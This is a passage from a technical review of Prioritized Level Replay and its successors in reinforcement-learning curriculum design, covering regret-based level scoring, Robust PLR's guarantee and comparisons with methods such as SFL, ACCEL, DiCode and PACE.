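| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
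| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Positive value loss equals learnability here, and MaxMC matches true regret once the agent has solved the level. None of the three scores can detect a solvable level that the agent has never solved, where true regret is highest.

The substitutes for regret behave differently when the value function is poor. If the agent predicts the same $v$ on every level, the expected positive value loss is $p(1-v)$, which rises with the success rate $p$. MaxMC then gives all previously solved levels the same score and unsolved levels a lower one. This fits the observation in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that both substitutes give unsolvable levels low scores but in practice favour levels with high success rates.

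#### The guarantee and Robust PLR

Jiang and colleagues model PLR as a game with one student and two teachers. One teacher chooses levels for replay and tries to maximise regret, while the other supplies random new levels. The researchers study the game's Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Let $B^+$ and $B^-$ be the highest and lowest possible returns, and let $p$ now stand for the share of episodes spent on replayed levels, not the success rate. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is within

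$$2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

of the lowest achievable. The inequality printed in the paper points the wrong way and would hold for any policy, but the text and proof support this version.

The proof compares the student's policy with the policy that would do best on the regret-seeking teacher's levels alone. At equilibrium, the student's policy is the best response to the whole mix of levels, so the other policy can't beat it on that mix. Replacing the random levels with more of that teacher's levels changes either policy's average return by at most $(1-p)(B^+ - B^-)$. The other policy can therefore outperform the student's by at most twice this amount on that teacher's levels alone.

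With returns between 0 and 1 and $p = 0.95$, the bound is 0.1. With $p = 0.5$ it is 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. Jiang and colleagues show that the loss can occur by constructing a game in which the student's worst-case regret exceeds the optimum by almost a quarter of the bound, because the student learns a policy that does moderately well on the many random levels.

All the slack comes from learning on random levels. Robust PLR (PLR⊥) therefore plays new levels only to score them and updates the agent only on replayed ones. This has the same effect as setting $p$ to 1 in the formula, so at equilibrium the agent has a minimax regret policy. Jiang and colleagues call the change counterintuitive, because the agent improves by training on less data.

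#### Mazes and Formula One tracks

They tested the idea on mazes and racing, with ten runs per method. Both versions of PLR used the same substitute score, MaxMC for the mazes and positive value loss for the racing, and both replayed levels half the time. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of learning from random levels. They don't test L1 value loss, and plain PLR's guarantee is empty at a replay rate of one half.

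In the maze task, the agent saw only a small area in front of it and trained on random mazes with up to 25 wall blocks. Jiang and colleagues then tested it on eight other kinds of maze, including labyrinths and grids of rooms.

The racing agent trained on randomly generated tracks and was tested on replicas of 20 Formula One circuits, which were too complex for the generator to produce. The table gives average test returns.

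| Method | Mazes | Formula One |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |
| Robust PLR, twice the steps | 0.7 | – |

The racing result is the stronger of the two. Robust PLR beat plain PLR by 31% with the same number of simulator steps and half as many updates. Its average was higher on all 20 tracks, although by only one point on the Dutch track. Its worst result in ten attempts, a measure closer to the theory than the average is, was also better on many tracks.

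In the mazes, the difference between Robust PLR and PLR after equal numbers of steps was within the noise. Robust PLR did significantly better only when it trained for twice as many steps, which gave it the same number of updates as PLR. The benefit also depended on the generator. When random mazes could contain up to 50 blocks, uniform sampling and all the replay methods solved nearly all the test mazes after 500 million steps.

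#### Limits of the theory

The guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues say they have no proof that it does. Monette and colleagues proved convergence for a different algorithm, which learns the probability of choosing each level by gradient steps. Their proof shows convergence only to a local solution, and they departed from its assumptions in their experiments to get better results.

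The theorem also assumes a teacher that maximises true regret. The experiments used substitutes for regret, and in the racing task a staleness coefficient of 0.7 meant that 70% of replays were chosen from the stored levels without using the scores. Robust PLR's success in that task therefore supports the explanation only indirectly, though it is evidence for the training method.

Minimax regret may itself be an incomplete goal. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that some regret may be impossible to remove, for instance when the agent can't see enough to act optimally on every level. Once the agent has reduced its worst-case regret as far as it can, the teacher keeps choosing the levels where no progress is possible, and learning stagnates even if the agent could still improve on other levels.

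### Where the explanations conflict

All three explanations give low priority to a mastered level whose return the agent predicts correctly. They differ over a solvable level that the agent has never solved. Under the Value Correction Hypothesis, this level should have low priority until the agent has the necessary skills, whereas a teacher that knew the true regret would rank it highest. PLR's progression from easy to hard levels on MiniGrid fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out regret as the explanation. If faster solutions earn more reward, easy unsolved levels have higher regret than hard ones, so such a teacher might also start with the easy levels.

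The Procgen results help distinguish better learning from reduced memorisation. The next table uses Garcin and colleagues' 2024 figures for four games. Each cell gives uniform sampling first and PLR second.

| Game | Training return | Test return | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaper | 4.4 → 7.2 | 4.5 → 7.1 | 1.06 → 1.72 |
| BigFish | 10.5 → 13.6 | 4.2 → 11.5 | 4.33 → 1.74 |
| FruitBot | 29.3 → 27.9 | 27.7 → 28.4 | 2.76 → 0.15 |
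| Miner | 12.6 → 11.3 | 9.3 → 9.6 | 4.81 → 4.36 |

Regularization can't explain the improvement on Leaper, where there was no generalization gap to close, mutual information rose, and the agent learned the game better. Mutual information also rose under PLR in four other games. In FruitBot, by contrast, PLR removed nearly all the information about level identity but barely changed the test return. BigFish, the source of much of PLR's average gain, shows both effects.

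Across all 16 games, PLR raised the test score by 30 points and the training score by 17, so the other 13 points came from a smaller gap between the two scores. Garcin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that regularization was the main reason for the better generalization, but the split appears more even in the later figures. Results from the strategy that mixed PLR with uniform sampling also suggest this, since it kept the gain in training score but had a larger gap than PLR alone. Garcin and colleagues take this as a sign that faster learning and better generalization have different causes, although the difference in test scores between the two strategies was within the noise.

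The regret guarantee has little bearing on these results. With a fixed set of 200 levels, the agent has no new levels left after its first pass, so Robust PLR and plain PLR would be almost the same. Even if levels were scored by true regret, the guarantee would cover the worst case among the training levels, while Procgen measures average performance on unseen ones. The theory is more relevant when levels are unlimited, as in the maze and racing tasks.

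The advice to ignore random levels is disputed. Monette and colleagues observe that methods that select high-scoring levels tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered ones. One possible reason is that random levels keep the training mix closer to the full range of levels, which may limit the kind of drift that Garcin and colleagues found in Miner.

The Value Correction Hypothesis and the regularization account also make conflicting demands on the value function. PLR can rank levels by learnability only if the value function predicts how well the agent does on each one. Unless it can do so from features that carry over to new levels, it has to recognise individual levels, which PLR is supposed to prevent. The better PLR works as regularization, the less reliably its scores may identify levels at the edge of the agent's ability.

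## Later studies that use it as a baseline

### Code and successors

Jiang and colleagues released their code, and other researchers were extending it before the end of 2021. In 2023 Jiang, Grefenstette, Rocktäschel and Michael Dennis released minimax, a library of curriculum methods written in JAX. JAX is a Python library that can run both the simulator and the agent on a graphics processor. Rutherford and colleagues say this makes training hundreds or thousands of times faster. They used JaxUED, a similar library from 2024, to train a PLR agent to steer a simulated robot, and training took about 42 minutes on one processor. Adding PLR to a comparison therefore takes little computing time. The JAX libraries mainly work with environments that are also written in JAX, which may be why studies keep using the same few test domains.

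Jiang's 2023 thesis presents PLR as the first of four steps towards open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps improving because training keeps supplying new challenges at the edge of its ability. The later steps are Robust PLR, ACCEL, and a variant of PLR that corrects for the mismatch between the curriculum's levels and those the agent will eventually face.

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps PLR's buffer but also adds edited copies of levels already in it. After the agent trains on a replayed level, the algorithm makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing a wall. The agent then plays the edited level, and the algorithm stores that level if its score is high enough. Complex levels can build up this way from an empty room, even if a random generator would almost never produce them.

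### Different algorithms under one name

Researchers often cite the original paper together with the one that introduced Robust PLR, and run some mixture of the two methods. A paper that reports beating "PLR" may therefore not have tested the ICML method.

Five studies from 2024 to 2026 use Prioritized Level Replay as a baseline in a range of settings. Rutherford and colleagues use simulated robots and grid worlds. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trains agents inside a learned simulation of Procgen games. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's instructions as well as its surroundings. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights down through several floors. *PACE* (Yuan,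 Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses both Craftax and MiniGrid.

The table compares the versions of PLR used in these studies with the original. A dash means the paper does not clearly give a value for PLR in its main text or settings table.

| Study | Score | Agent learns from new levels? | Replay rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2021 | L1 value loss | Yes | 0.5 or 0.95 (unlimited levels) | 0.1 |
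| Rutherford and colleagues | MaxMC or positive value loss | Both versions tested | 0.5 or 0.95 | 1.0, or top 32 levels only |
| Güzel and colleagues | Positive TD-errors | – | 0.5 | – |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | Estimated regret | No | – | – |
| Mitsides and colleagues | MaxMC | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, "PLR" | L1 value loss | Yes | – | – |
| Yuan and colleagues, "PLR⊥" | MaxMC or positive value loss | No | – | – |

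Only Yuan and colleagues tested the original score. The change in β from the original 0.1 to 1.0 also matters. With β = 0.1, score-based draws almost always pick the top-ranked level, but with β = 1.0 they pick it only about 11% of the time in a buffer of 4,000 levels, the size Mitsides and colleagues used.

### Trouble with chance outcomes

The group that invented the original score was the first to question it. In *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* (2021), Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues pointed out that value loss cannot distinguish what the agent has yet to learn from what is impossible to predict. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor with a goal hidden at one end. Even with a perfect search strategy, it can't know in advance which end has the goal, so its predictions will be wrong and the level will keep a high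 score. If the rewards themselves are random, the score can grow without limit as they become more variable.

Procgen levels have no such randomness, but different levels can look alike to the agent, which has a similar effect. Korshunova and colleagues therefore tried scoring levels by how much the agent's returns varied over 12 extra episodes. They used two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a level that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with success rate $p$, these are

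$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The standard deviation ranks such levels in the same order as learnability does. The coefficient of variation ranks levels the agent rarely wins highest, with a value of 3 at a success rate of 10%, 1 at 50% and about 0.33 at 90%.

On the six Procgen games that reward only completing a level, PLR with either measure did at least as well as with L1 value loss. Results on the other games were mixed. In CaveFlyer, the agent can collect extra points by destroying objects, which adds variation that has little to do with reaching the goal. The coefficient of variation did badly on Plunder, perhaps because it picked levels that were too hard from the start. The standard deviation did poorly on StarPilot and BigFish, where average returns differ a lot between levels.

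Over all 16 games, neither measure improved on L1 value loss. Choosing the better measure for each game would have improved results markedly, but Korshunova and colleagues made that choice after seeing the test scores. Their step counts also exclude the 12 extra episodes per level, which make the method impractical in its current form.

"Prioritized Level Replay" also tests two other versions of value loss that bear on later work. Positive value loss, now a common score in "PLR" baselines, tended to do worse on Procgen than the original. Setting $\lambda$ to 1, which gives $2p(1-p)$ in the win-or-lose calculation, did worse than uniform sampling on most games, though with only one run per game. The likely cause is noise, since the score then depends on the full return of a single episode.

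Korshunova and colleagues suggested another reason why PLR works. PPO multiplies its policy updates by the same advantage estimates that PLR uses to score levels, so high-scoring levels tend to change the network more. Larger updates might speed up training and improve generalization, much as high learning rates can. They didn't test this, but PACE later scored levels by the size of the update.

### Levels the agent has already mastered

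Rutherford and colleagues made the most detailed criticism of the scores that replaced L1 value loss. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot uses laser distance readings to reach a goal without hitting anything. Using their best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC, they collected 2,500 random levels, divided equally among ten bands of the agent's success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate and learnability.

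MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as highly as half-solved ones.

The levels PLR stored during training point the same way. Learnability can be at most 0.25, and the next table gives averages over training.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
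|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| Random levels with the highest learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

The levels in PLR's buffer were hardly more learnable than a random sample. The comparison is rough because the random levels come from runs with a different agent, but the buffer's higher mean success rate suggests that PLR mostly filtered out levels the agent never solved.

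This criticism may not apply to the original method. Rutherford and colleagues trained PLR only with the regret substitutes. They repeated the correlation analysis for L1 value loss in an appendix, but only plotted the result, without discussing it. L1 value loss may well fail differently: when an agent can't tell levels apart and expects to win most of them, it may favour levels the agent has no chance of winning, including impossible ones.

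### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose a replacement, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which measures success rates directly. In the single-robot experiments, the current agent plays 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, without learning from them. The algorithm calculates $p(1-p)$ for every level, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, and keeps the top 100. The agent trains on random draws from these for 50 updates, and then the algorithm builds a new list. In other domains, each training batch can also include fresh random levels.

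To test robustness, the researchers sampled 10,000 random solvable levels. They had each agent play every level ten times and selected the fraction on which it did worst. The agent then played those levels again, and only the second round counted, because some levels would have been selected through bad luck. The researchers compared SFL with PLR and random levels in four domains, and with ACCEL in three of them.

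- With a single robot, all methods had similar success rates over the full 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on each agent's worst levels.
- With four robots at once, PLR and ACCEL failed to beat training on random levels. SFL clearly beat all of them.
- On MiniGrid mazes, most methods scored about the same on hand-designed tests, and SFL was ahead on the worst levels.
- On XLand-MiniGrid, where the rules and goals change from task to task, SFL beat both PLR and random sampling.

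They also tested whether regret itself was the problem. For the single robot, they replaced learnability with the failure rate, $1-p$, and allowed only solvable levels, which comes close to true regret. This version matched SFL. Scoring levels by regret therefore works well when the regret is known, and the problem is estimating it. When the researchers included unsolvable levels, the same score did badly, because the agent always fails those levels, which gives them the highest score.

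Replacing MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL improved both, which supports the claim that the score was their main weakness. SFL still did better, so the rest of its design also seems to help. A crude rule that gave the same score to every level the agent sometimes won and sometimes lost also beat PLR on JaxNav and XLand-MiniGrid, though by less than SFL did. Much of the gain may therefore come from dropping levels the agent always wins or always loses.

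At the single-robot settings, SFL uses 10 million extra simulator steps to build each new list of levels, then trains for about 6.6 million steps before building the next. The run took only 9% longer than PLR, because a graphics processor can play thousands of levels in parallel and scoring requires no gradient calculations. Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL slightly fewer updates to offset the extra time, but this would be much harder to do on a slow simulator. They also warn that random sampling may find few valid levels when the space of possible levels is vast.

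SFL is also limited to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Mitsides and colleagues point out that a level decided by chance could stay near a 50% success rate forever, and SFL would keep choosing it. Korshunova and colleagues had found much the same weakness in value loss.

### When most levels are impossible

Robust PLR did far better than random sampling in one experiment by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. They paired random MiniGrid levels with random instructions, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, because the level often lacked an object the instruction named or the agent couldn't reach it. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while those trained with Robust PLR or ACCEL did well. By the end of training, nearly all the pairs in the Robust PLR and ACCEL buffers were solvable.

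The researchers then restricted the instructions to objects in the level, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Training on random pairs now matched the other methods, with about 92% success on hand-designed tests. Robust PLR and ACCEL gained only 1–3% from the change, so their large advantage had come mainly from filtering out impossible pairs.

This fits the evidence from JaxNav. Even a poor estimate of regret can keep impossible levels out of the buffer, but finding the most useful solvable levels is harder. When solvable pairs were rare, however, ACCEL learned faster at first than the other curriculum method and did better on the worst cases.

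### Craftax and MiniGrid in 2026

In Craftax, PLR chooses among random seeds. Mitsides and colleagues explain that the seed determines the terrain and the placement of resources, but doesn't change the rules or the order in which skills depend on each other. The agent always needs wood before stone and stone before iron, so PLR can't start it on an easier version of the game by choosing a different seed.

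They trained each method for 2 billion steps, with eight runs, and tested it on 1,024 unseen worlds. The strongest baseline used no curriculum and had a mean return of 41.59. PLR, SFL and random sampling from a reused set of seeds did not improve on it.

Their own method, DiCode, which beat the PLR baseline, has a large language model write the levels as programs. The model takes an earlier level and the agent's results, describes a new level, and then writes code that sets the starting equipment, the strength of the monsters and the goal. DiCode keeps the working programs in an archive and chooses among them with PLR's replay formula, using learnability as the score.

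DiCode reached a return of 48.55, a gain of 17%, and its agents sometimes won late fights that the baselines never won. The return fell to 42.82 when the language model could choose the goal but not change the world, so most of the gain came from creating levels that differ in useful ways. No ablation isolates the contribution of PLR's replay formula. Training took about 32 hours, compared with 9 for the version without a curriculum.

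Yuan and colleagues propose a different score. Their method, PACE, makes a trial update to the agent's network on each level and measures how far the parameters $\theta$ move:

$$S = \frac{1}{\alpha}\lVert\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

For a small step of size $\alpha$ along the exact gradient, this approximates the improvement in the agent's objective on that level. Actual PPO updates are noisier and more complicated, and Yuan and colleagues present the derivation only as motivation. A large update isn't necessarily useful, since unpredictable rewards can also produce large updates.

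They tested agents on 12 hand-designed MiniGrid mazes after 245 million training steps and on 20 Craftax worlds after about a billion steps, with ten runs per method.

| Method | MiniGrid solve rate | Craftax reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 60% | 27.7 |
| PLR with L1 value loss | 70% | 25.4 |
| Robust PLR | 65% | 23.8 |
| ACCEL | 65% | 22.7 |
| PACE | 83% | 31.2 |

On MiniGrid, the ICML version of PLR was the strongest baseline, ahead of Robust PLR on 9 of the 12 mazes. The gap is small compared with the variation between runs, and the training budgets are unclear. Yuan and colleagues list the same numbers of updates and simulator steps for every method, although Robust PLR needs extra steps to score new levels without learning from them. Still, the result doesn't suggest that Robust PLR, the newer variant, is the stronger baseline.

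PACE's lead is also less certain than it appears from the averages. The researchers chose their settings using the same 12 mazes they report results on. The interquartile means are 96% for PACE and 81% for PLR, and the confidence intervals overlap.

On Craftax, PLR scored below random sampling on 17 of the 20 worlds. The paper reports these baselines inconsistently. Its main text lists Robust PLR as the strongest, with an interquartile mean of 0.618, but the appendix gives Robust PLR 0.409 and ranks random sampling first at 0.603. The results for individual worlds match the appendix.

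### PLR inside a learned simulator

Güzel and colleagues applied PLR in a setting with no level generator. They recorded a million steps of play in each of seven Procgen games and trained a world model, a neural network that predicts the next image from recent images and actions. A separate network predicted rewards and when an episode would end. The agent then learned entirely inside this simulation.

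A "level" in this setup is a starting image from the recordings plus a length for the imagined episode. PLR stores these pairs and replays the ones with the highest scores. The score is computed by discarding negative TD-errors and then summing the rest. Positive value loss sums first and then discards negative totals, so positive and negative errors can cancel out within each sum.

The fairest test of PLR here is against the same world model with random starting images and random episode lengths. PLR improved the return on unseen levels in all seven games, by 16% to 41% and by about 25% on average. Each game had only three runs, but most of the gains were large compared with the variation between runs. Returns rose by 17% on Maze and 33% on Heist, two games where the original PLR had made little or no difference. In CoinRun, PLR began to prioritise much longer imagined episodes after about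 4 million of the 5 million training steps.
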